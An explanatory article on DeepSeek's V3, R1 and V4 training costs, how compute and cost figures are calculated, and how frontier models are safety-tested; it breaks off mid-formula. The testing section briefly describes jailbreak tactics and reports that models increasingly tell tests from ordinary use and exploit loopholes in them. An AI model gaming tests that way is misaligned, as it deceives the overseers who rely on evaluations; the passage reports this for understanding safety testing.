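# Low-cost training of frontier AI models and its effects on security and safety testing

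## How frontier models are trained, paid for and tested

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time. The best known are large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than a hundred experts. Low-cost training means reaching similar performance for far less. It drew wide attention in December 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published two models that came close to the leading American ones and reported a computing bill of under six million dollars for the first. People have argued since then about what that bill covered. They have also argued about how cheap training would affect security,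 including who would get dangerous capabilities, how soon, and how carefully anyone would test the models first.

### The training pipeline

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (called parameters or weights) that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training changes these numbers a little at a time so that the outputs improve by some measure. Developers first collect and clean the data, then train the model in two stages.

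In pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the right token more likely next time. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage usually takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and 14.8 trillion tokens for its December model, DeepSeek-V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant.

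Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

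DeepSeek's January model, R1, shows how much the automatic kind can do. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, the company took the V3 base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether, as it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote sixteen answers to each question. Each answer received a reward, mostly for being correct, and the training program then compared it with the other fifteen by this formula:

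advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the comparison doesn't change the model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, about 5.3 million answers in all. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added rounds of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded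 helpful and harmless replies.

The two stages can require very different amounts of computing. Post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, or less than 0.2 per cent. That share is a poor guide to later models, because developers have been getting more of their gains from post-training and from giving models more computing time before they answer. Bengio and colleagues count this as one of the main changes of 2025.

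An open-weight model, such as V3 or R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### How developers count compute

Compute is the computation used to train or run a model. The more practical of its two common units is the GPU-hour, which is one hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most of this computation. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip for every trillion tokens of pre-training, which took about 88 hours, or 3.7 days, on 2,048 chips. Pre-training on all 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took around 54 days.

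Developers can estimate the cost of a training run by multiplying the GPU-hours it used by the hourly rent of a chip. DeepSeek calculated its figure of $5.576 million this way, assuming a rent of two dollars. Developers who own their chips pay for them differently, and all developers also pay for data, skilled staff and the experiments that come before the final training run, which produces the released model.

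The weakness of the GPU-hour is that an hour on a fast chip does more than an hour on a slow one. Researchers who want to compare models trained on different hardware count floating-point operations, or FLOP, instead. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number a neural network uses. Developers rarely publish a count, but a standard approximation gives one from two facts about the model:

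training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes roughly four more. The rule leaves out experiments, failed attempts and some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also overstates part of the computation in reinforcement learning, because generating an answer takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, and the rest are needed only if the model is trained on that answer.

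The word "active" matters a good deal. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model: its network contains many separate blocks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters take part in processing any one token. The rule then gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Someone who used the total parameter count by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much.

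*DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a blog note by the software developer Willison dated 26 December 2024, offers a rough check by comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that took 30.84 million GPU-hours and about 15 trillion tokens to train. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so the rule gives it about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or eleven times V3's figure. The ratio of GPU-hours is also eleven, a surprisingly close match for such a crude rule.

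### What safety testing consists of

Before releasing a frontier model, a careful developer wants to know what harm it could help someone do and whether the safeguards against that harm work. These questions need separate tests.

Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities by giving the model sets of difficult questions, or tasks in a simulated environment, and measuring how far it gets. In cybersecurity they can use "capture the flag" exercises, designed for training people, in which the player has to break through a defence or find hidden information. In biology they try to establish whether the model could give a novice real help towards a weapon. Several companies have decided in advance how to respond to such results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that Bengio and colleagues describe, requires security controls and safeguards for a model that reaches a "High" level of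 capability, and a halt to further development at "Critical" until stricter standards are in place. In 2025 multiple developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests had not shown that the models could give novices meaningful help, but could not rule it out either.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse. DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, trained a separate scoring model on them, and used its scores as a reward in training R1. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters that block harmful requests and replies, or staff and software that monitor accounts for misuse. Filters and monitoring work only where somebody runs them, so they are not included with downloaded weights.

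Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the model. They rephrase a forbidden request, split it into innocent-looking steps, or write elaborate prompts to get round the refusals (a "jailbreak"). Unlike a fixed set of questions, red-teaming can be adapted to the model being tested. Because the outcome depends heavily on who the attackers are, what tools and access they have, and how many rounds they get, a short, unsuccessful attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

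Outsiders such as independent auditors, academic red teams or government institutes do some of this work before release. They have less reason than the developer to favour the product and may check things the developer did not. But they depend on the developer for access, and often get little. Bengio and colleagues found that external checks on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks were still limited, that there were no standardised audits, and that most risk management was still voluntary apart from a few legal requirements.

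All of this has to fit into the testing window, the time that a developer or outside evaluator has to test a model before its release. Some tests can run during training, but the definitive ones need the finished model, and each late change to the weights makes earlier results somewhat less reliable. The frameworks also commonly call for two rounds of testing, one to measure capabilities and another to judge the remaining risk once safeguards are in place. Testing has also become harder because models are now more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability even after testing for it.

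### Security posture

The term "security posture" comes from computer security. The entry *security posture* in the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as "the security status of an enterprise's networks, information, and systems". That status depends on the people, hardware, software and policies available, and on the enterprise's ability to manage its defence and react as circumstances change. The *Glossary* collects terms from technical publications, and NIST advises readers not to treat them as official or preferred.

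Still, the definition is useful because it covers people and policies as well as machines, and because it includes the capacity to react. An organisation with good locks but no plan for a break-in has a weak posture. However, the definition is too narrow for AI because it covers only one enterprise. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, both the hospital's defences and the developer's efforts to make the model refuse matter. For frontier models, it makes sense to describe posture in three layers.

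Developer security is how well a developer protects its weights, methods and outputs. A thief who copies the weights has the model itself. Someone who learns the methods can save on experiments, and someone who collects enough outputs can use them for distillation.

Model safety is how well the developer and others have tested a model and safeguarded it against misuse. The tests above examine this layer.

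Outside readiness is how well everyone other than the developer can defend against misuse of a model, whoever made it. It includes how quickly companies fix faulty software, the controls on materials needed for a biological attack, and what Bengio and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it.

A single decision can affect the layers differently. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up protecting them. It also makes the model's safeguards easier to remove, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and it cannot recall the model if a problem turns up later. More of the defence then depends on outside readiness. But publication also lets independent researchers examine the model closely, and some will find faults the developer missed.

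### The market shock of January 2025

DeepSeek released V3's weights on 25 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, whose chips had made it a favoured AI investment, fell 17 per cent. The company lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put the combined loss among chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI at more than $1 trillion. Investors feared that good models would now need fewer chips, and therefore fewer data centres and less electricity; Vistra, a power company, lost 28 per cent. Most American stocks nevertheless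 rose that day (Choe, 2025, *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut*). Investors had also received a muddled account of DeepSeek's costs. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap as Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, compared a cost of "under $6 million" with what OpenAI had reportedly spent on its reasoning model o1, but that figure was for V3, while the model that rivalled o1 was R1. DeepSeek disclosed the extra cost of training R1, $294,000, only in September 2025, in documents covered by Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

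People often conflate three claims that came out of the episode. The first is that frontier models are now cheap to train. Willison made this claim a month before the crash, writing that "it's now possible to train a frontier-class model" for less than $6 million. He added that he meant the 2024 frontier, but people often left that out when they repeated the claim.

Some also claim that cheaper training spreads capabilities, including dangerous ones, to people who could not have afforded them before. Bengio and colleagues support a version of this claim, arguing that distillation and methods for training across scattered computers increasingly let developers with modest resources build powerful systems.

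The remaining claim is that low-cost training shortens testing. A company that expects a rival to match its model soon and cheaply has a reason to cut testing short and release early. Bengio and colleagues say that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, but they make this point about competition in general and do not link it to the cost of training.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Perhaps a follower can train cheaply only because someone else has already paid to advance the frontier. In that case the first claim is false, but capabilities might still spread. A company may also rush its tests because it believes its rivals have become cheap and fast, even if that belief is based on a misread number.

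## What a training cost figure measures

"The cost of training" can refer to at least four different sums. The smallest is the rental value of the final training run, which is its GPU-hours multiplied by an hourly rent. The second, R&D compute, covers all the developer's spending on computing for the model, including experiments, failed attempts and synthetic data (training material that other models generate). The third is the price of the hardware a company owns, which it can also use for other models and other business. The fourth, total company spending, adds salaries, data, electricity and the cost of serving customers. For DeepSeek, the published figures and outside estimates range from under $6 million to about $1.6 billion, and they can all be roughly right because they measure different things.

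### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The widely cited figure is the rental value of 2.788 million GPU-hours, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks down by stage. The table below also lists the stages of R1, which DeepSeek priced the same way the following September.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
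| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creation of fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training of R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 total covered only the official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers retrain a model with one component removed or changed to find out whether that component is worth having. A project like V3 needs many of these experiments. The figure also includes little or no repeated work, because the final run went unusually well and no failure forced the team to return to an earlier saved version. A less experienced team following the same plan might well have to pay to repeat some of the training.

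To improve V3's reasoning, DeepSeek trained it on material from a model in its R1 series. The 5,000 hours listed for post-training don't include the cost of developing that model.

The total also depends on the rent of $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour the same run would cost $4.2 million, and at $3.00 it would cost $8.4 million. Rent is a reasonable way to spread a chip's price over its working life, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone can get the chip. US export controls barred sales of the H800 to China in 2023, so a Chinese competitor with the money could still have struggled to repeat the run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips.

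### Whether the number is plausible

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated its GPU-hours. Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, checked the reported figure by calculating how much of their computing capacity the chips would have had to use.

Pre-training V3 required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek did much of this work in an eight-bit number format, which is less precise than the usual sixteen-bit one but faster. Epoch AI assumed a version of the H800 that can perform at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. In 2.664 million hours, such chips could have performed

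2.664 million × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

DeepSeek's training needed about 23 per cent of the computation its chips could theoretically have done in the reported hours. This share, called hardware utilisation, never comes close to 100 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. High utilisation is especially hard to achieve with mixture-of-experts models, since the experts sit on different chips and every token has to travel between them. Even so, 23 per cent is unspectacular, and Epoch AI concluded that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. If DeepSeek had secretly used five times as many hours, utilisation would have been below 5 per cent, a very poor result for a team that put so much effort into efficiency.

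Anyone can confirm the size of the network from the published weights, but only DeepSeek's report supports the other input to the check, the 14.8 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek could have trained on much more text than it reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers weak evidence against this. A common rule of thumb recommends about twenty training tokens per parameter, which for 671 billion parameters comes to 13.4 trillion, close to the reported number. But developers often depart from the rule, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 37 tokens per parameter. The paper's formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, against the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's almost entirely because it assumes a lower price for computing, about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

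The method can also be tested on Llama, which comes from a different company. Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours, on H100 chips with sixteen-bit arithmetic, imply a utilisation of about 33 per cent. This figure is also plausible, which suggests that the calculation isn't simply biased in DeepSeek's favour.

At two dollars an hour, Llama's final run would cost about $62 million. That figure is comparable to V3's $5.6 million because both count the same thing. The comparison may slightly favor Llama, since *Rethinking LLM Advancement* describes the H100 as the better chip and judges Llama's performance comparable to V3's or worse. On this narrowest measure, V3 cost roughly one-eleventh as much as Llama. DeepSeek's saving over other rivals was probably smaller. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of training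 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, at tens of millions of dollars. These gaps are all far smaller than the one between $5.6 million and an American company's annual budget.

### R1's $294,000

R1's headline cost figure, published later, was even easier to misread. The DeepSeek team disclosed it in the supplement to their *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Using 512 H800 chips, they trained R1-Zero in about 198 hours and R1 in roughly 80. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, which comes to $294,000 at two dollars each.

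A Reuters report carried by CTV News described this as "a total of 80 hours" on the 512 chips. That can't be right, because 80 hours on 512 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost only about $82,000. The 80 hours cover only the last stage. DeepSeek also included the cost of R1-Zero, which belongs in the total because the company cleaned up some of R1-Zero's answers and used them to train R1.

The supplement's table has no separate line for fine-tuning on the finished examples, but this would add little to the total. DeepSeek had about 800,000 examples averaging 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens, and trained on them two or three times. At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, three passes would take about 2,300 hours and cost under $5,000. The table also leaves out a larger item, the hours DeepSeek spent on preparatory experiments with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters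 on older A100 chips.

Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had guessed that R1's additional training cost about $1 million. It had to assume how many answers the model generated at each training step, and its assumptions imply about 520 million answers for R1-Zero. The real number was about 5.3 million, a hundred times fewer, so the estimate came within a factor of four partly by luck. Putting the real number into Epoch AI's formula gives a rough check on the hours for R1-Zero:

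5.3 million answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 operations ≈ 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That would be about 1 per cent of what the chips could have done in 101,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimated the average length of 4,000 tokens from a chart in the first version of the paper. The true average may be higher, but tripling the estimate still gives less than 4 per cent. Low utilisation is normal in reinforcement learning, where chips generate answers one token at a time and may have to wait for the longest answer to finish. As with V3, nothing in the arithmetic suggests that DeepSeek reported too few hours. The amount of computing DeepSeek eventually reported for R1 was small, whereas Patel and colleagues had argued in January that DeepSeek was withholding the figure because it would reveal a larger stock of chips.

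R1 also needed V3's base model to start from. Scientific American ran the news under a line saying that DeepSeek had made the model "for $300,000", although the article explained that this was in addition to about $6 million for the base. The two disclosed figures add up to $5.87 million, and R1's own stages account for 5 per cent of that. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* made the same correction, but also reported estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Estimates that high must include more than the final run.

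### From the final run to all R&D compute

DeepSeek did not give the cost of the research behind V3 in either disclosure, so outsiders can only estimate it. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* explains that teams usually try out ideas on thousands of small models, most with one to seven billion parameters, and spend very little time at full size on anything that might fail. For Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the newsletter's author and his team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a method. A table like DeepSeek's would have counted only one of them. He estimated that pre-training experiments for V3 took two to four times the reported compute, which would add $11 million to $22 million at DeepSeek's price. This is an informed guess by someone who does this kind of work, made without data from DeepSeek.

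Better evidence became available in January 2026, when two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published through Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these amounts with the cost of the models the companies had released.

For MiniMax they took the spending from October 2024 to September 2025, which was $141 million. For Z.ai they took July 2024 to June 2025, which was $216 million. They matched each period to models released one quarter later, on the reasoning that a company pays for a model's development some months before the public sees it. The companies hadn't said what each final run cost, so Denain and Wu converted estimates of training compute into dollars:

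cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The utilisation and price were unknown, and the FLOP count was uncertain for some models, so the cost estimates come from running the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. For pre-training, most values fell between 15 and 35 per cent for utilisation and between $1.50 and $3.00 for the price.

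The formula's estimate for V3's pre-training depends heavily on these ranges. It is about $2.6 million with the most favourable ends of both ranges and the eight-bit peak speed. With the least favourable ends, it is about $12 million, nearly five times as much. DeepSeek's own figure of $5.3 million falls well within that range.

Denain and Wu found that final training runs, which produce the models customers use, accounted for 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at OpenAI in 2024 at 9.6 per cent, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. At all three companies, most R&D compute spending went to other work.

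The exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video-generating model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the share to about 12 per cent, but this is too low because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the research behind those runs. Z.ai's share may be too high. The company disclosed its payments to outside computing providers but not the cost of research on its own hardware, so its real R&D spending was probably somewhat larger. For OpenAI, both the total and the part spent on final runs are outside estimates.

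These are also shares of money, and shares of computation could be different. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than a carefully planned final run, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If so, final runs account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the dollars spent, and the budget alone isn't enough to work out how much computation a developer used.

With these warnings, the shares give a sense of scale for DeepSeek. Dividing the combined $5.87 million for V3 and R1 by each of them gives:

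- at MiniMax's share, $5.87 million ÷ 0.226 ≈ $26 million
- at Z.ai's share, $5.87 million ÷ 0.123 ≈ $48 million
- at OpenAI's share, $5.87 million ÷ 0.096 ≈ $61 million

This is an illustration rather than an estimate of DeepSeek's spending, because nobody outside the company knows its share. The three percentages also cover all of a company's work in a year, including work on models it never released, while the $5.87 million covers a single family of models. Some of the research behind V3 had already been used for its predecessor, V2, and it isn't clear which model's cost should include it.

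Willison's claim that a frontier-class model was now possible for less than $6 million holds for a team that already has the method, the data and the chips. A team that had to develop the method itself would need several times as much for computing alone. Even $61 million is small compared with what the largest American companies spend, so DeepSeek's low cost is still an achievement, though a less extreme one. Part of the saving may also have come from the work of others, including any outputs from rival models in the training data, which no table of GPU-hours includes.

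### Hardware and company spending

Patel and colleagues gave the largest figure in the dispute. They wrote that the $6 million figure was "wrong" and estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and a weaker version called the H20. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of, and the two companies used them for trading and serving users as well as for research and training.

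A fleet worth $1.6 billion is compatible with a training run worth $5.6 million because V3 used only 2,048 chips, about 4 per cent of the supposed fleet, for 57 days. SemiAnalysis's numbers imply an average of $32,000 per chip, so the V3 cluster would have cost roughly $66 million to buy. If chips last four years, 57 days use up just under 4 per cent of their working life, or about $2.5 million worth of hardware. If the $944 million for operation covers the same four years, running the cluster for 57 days would add roughly $1.5 million. The total of about $4 million is somewhat less than DeepSeek's $5.6 million, as one might expect, because a company renting out chips also wants a profit.

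Patel and colleagues objected to treating the cost of a final run as the cost of the whole project. They compared this to taking one line from a product's bill of materials. The objection is sound, but it applies more to the headlines than to DeepSeek, which had stated what its figure excluded. Interconnects had also called the cited numbers untrue, and later added a note clarifying that it mostly meant the public reaction.

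The size of DeepSeek's fleet is much less certain than the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis presented its estimate as a belief based on its own analysis, and Interconnects cited outside estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 chips, measured in equivalents of the older, slower A100. According to the Reuters report, US officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s bought after the export controls began, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. Patel and colleagues wrote that High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, and DeepSeek later acknowledged for the first time, in the *Nature* supplement, that it owned A100s. DeepSeek therefore certainly had more hardware than the V3 cluster, but how much more remains unsettled.

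Owned hardware is a poor measure of what a model costs. MiniMax rents all its R&D computing from cloud providers, so by this measure its models would have cost nothing, although it spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year. Hardware is a better guide to what a company could do next, because a developer with 50,000 chips can test more ideas, or train a much larger model, than one with 2,048.

Total company spending is broader still. Interconnects estimated that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost around $500 million and suggested that the same work in the United States could easily cost over $1 billion. Most of the spending would be on computing. The rest includes electricity, which can exceed $10 million a year for a cluster of 10,000 chips or more, and a research staff large enough for the V3 paper to have 139 technical authors. The author said he knew little about business costs in China,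 so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude at most. It still explains how a company could report a $5.6 million training run and need very rich backers.

### Cost claims for later models

When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, a similar headline figure appeared. Foxxelabs' *DeepSeek V4's $5.2M Training Cost Disrupts US AI Dominance* claims that DeepSeek trained a model with one trillion parameters for an estimated $5.2 million. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This basic error makes the Foxxelabs article's cost estimate less credible.

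The cost doesn't survive a simple calculation either. V4-Pro, the larger model, uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about three times V3's computation. At V3's cost per operation, pre-training alone would cost almost $16 million. To do it for $5.2 million on the same chips at the same rent, DeepSeek would have needed a utilisation of nearly 70 per cent, which is three times its utilisation for V3 and twice the top of Denain and Wu's usual range. Newer or cheaper chips could reduce the cost, so $16 million is only a rough estimate, but the $5.2 million figure needs a source in DeepSeek's own accounts before it is repeated.

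V4-Flash, the smaller model, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At V3's rate, that would cost around $4 million, less than V3 itself. For both models, the calculation also leaves out substantial post-training. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used distillation to combine their skills in one model. Post-training was a negligible share of V3's cost, but for a model made this way, an estimate based on pre-training alone could miss much more.

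## Where the savings come from

Compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute, depends on hardware price-performance (how many operations a dollar buys when the chips run at full speed), on utilisation, and on algorithmic efficiency, the performance obtained per operation. Performance has no natural unit, so researchers usually fix a level of it and ask what reaching that level costs:

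cost = operations needed ÷ (peak operations per dollar × utilisation)

A developer can therefore save by finding cheaper chips, keeping them busier or needing fewer operations. V3 took about one-eleventh as many GPU-hours to train as Llama 3.1 405B, and nearly all of that saving came from needing fewer operations. The chips ran at similar speeds, about 340 trillion operations a second each for DeepSeek and 330 trillion for Meta. The two models also trained on similar amounts of text, but V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with Llama's 405 billion.

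### V3's techniques

That small number comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. For each token, the network calculates a score for every expert and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The work has to be spread evenly, because if too many tokens go to a few experts, the chips holding those experts fall behind while the rest sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the team instead added a small bias to each expert's score. They lowered the bias after any training step in which the expert was overloaded and raised it when the expert was underused. The bias affects which experts a token goes to, but not how much weight their output gets.

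Using 37 of 671 billion parameters cuts the operations per token by a factor of eighteen, but that overstates the saving, because a model that used all 671 billion would probably perform better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* collects several fairer comparisons, between models of equal performance. An earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40 per cent of the compute, a gain of 2.5 times. Google's Switch Transformer trained about seven times faster than an ordinary model that did the same number of operations per token. V3's gain over Llama 3.1 was elevenfold, although according to the paper the chips and other algorithms also differed. Mixture-of-experts may therefore explain only part of that gain, and the rest may come from better data, other improvements, or weaknesses in Llama.

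The design requires all 671 billion parameters to stay in memory, spread over many chips that must constantly send tokens to one another. In training V3, this communication took about as long as the computation, so doing the two in turn would have left the chips' arithmetic units idle about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, works on two batches of data at once, one passing forwards through the network and the other backwards, so that the chips can compute on one batch while they exchange data for the other. Perfect overlap would halve the total time. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four machines, because the links between machines carried 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 inside a machine. These methods required the chips to store two copies of the model's parameters and set aside some of their processing units for communication.

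In theory, eight-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as the usual sixteen-bit kind, but it covers a much narrower range of values. Developers fit a block of numbers into that range by scaling them all together, so a single extreme value can shrink the others almost to zero. DeepSeek reduced this problem by separately scaling small groups, some with only 128 numbers. It also found that the H800 chip kept running totals too imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in one test, so it moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations in higher precision, so the actual speed less than doubled. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the sixteen-bit result.

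These two techniques raised the number of operations each chip performed per hour. V3 only matched Llama on this measure, but without the techniques, slow communication would have cancelled out a good part of what the mixture-of-experts design saved.

V3's compressed attention memory mostly saves money after training, when people use the model. A language model generates each new token by referring to the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. It stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. V3 instead stores one short compressed list for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Pre-training hardly benefits, because the model processes whole passages at once and doesn't need the cache. Reinforcement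 learning benefits more, because the model generates millions of answers.

### What V4 changed

DeepSeek kept the mixture-of-experts design for V4, and the most direct change to training was a new optimiser, Muon. An optimiser is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. Muon treats each block of weights as a whole and evens out the size of the changes in different directions. DeepSeek says this made learning faster and more stable.

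Other changes made training slower. V4 has wider connections between its layers, which improve performance but lengthen the main stage of each training step by 6.7 per cent. V4 also had sudden jumps in prediction error, which were rare in V3. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two remedies: capping extreme values inside the experts, and choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights. The second slows training by about 20 per cent while it is on, so the system switches it on only after a jump. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either works.

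The smaller model, V4-Flash, gives some idea of the net saving in pre-training. It has 13 billion active parameters, against 37 billion for V3.2, an updated V3. In DeepSeek's own comparison of the base models, before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks but did worse on some coding and mathematics tests. The saving in compute was proportionally smaller than the cut in active parameters, because V4-Flash trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3. Its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only a quarter less than V3's. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to better data as well as to the design and training methods.

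The savings in running V4 are much larger. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's operations per token and 10 per cent of its KV cache, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10 and 7 per cent. In some layers, V4 merges the stored entries for every four tokens into one, which leaves 250,000 entries for a million tokens, and V4-Pro then uses only the 1,024 most relevant. In other layers, it merges the entries for every 128 tokens and uses all of the roughly 7,800 that result. The percentages for operations and KV cache do not apply to training costs, because pre-training began with passages of only about 4,000 tokens, where attention accounts for much less of the work.

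Training a model sometimes includes running it, as when the model generates answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek wrote new software that overlaps communication with computation in smaller pieces, and measured speed-ups of 1.50 to 1.73 times for ordinary use and up to 1.96 times for tasks such as generating those answers. As post-training grows, cheaper running will lower the cost of training too.

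### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed to reach a given performance falls each year. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 3 × 10²⁴ a year from now and 10²⁴ in two years. Published estimates of the yearly reduction for pre-training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

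The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. Ho and colleagues obtained it in 2024 from a statistical analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the gains developers have since made in post-training and is now mainly of historical interest.

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the figure at about six times a year, with a range from one to fifty. Its paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single capability score and used the relation

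capability = k × log(compute) + b

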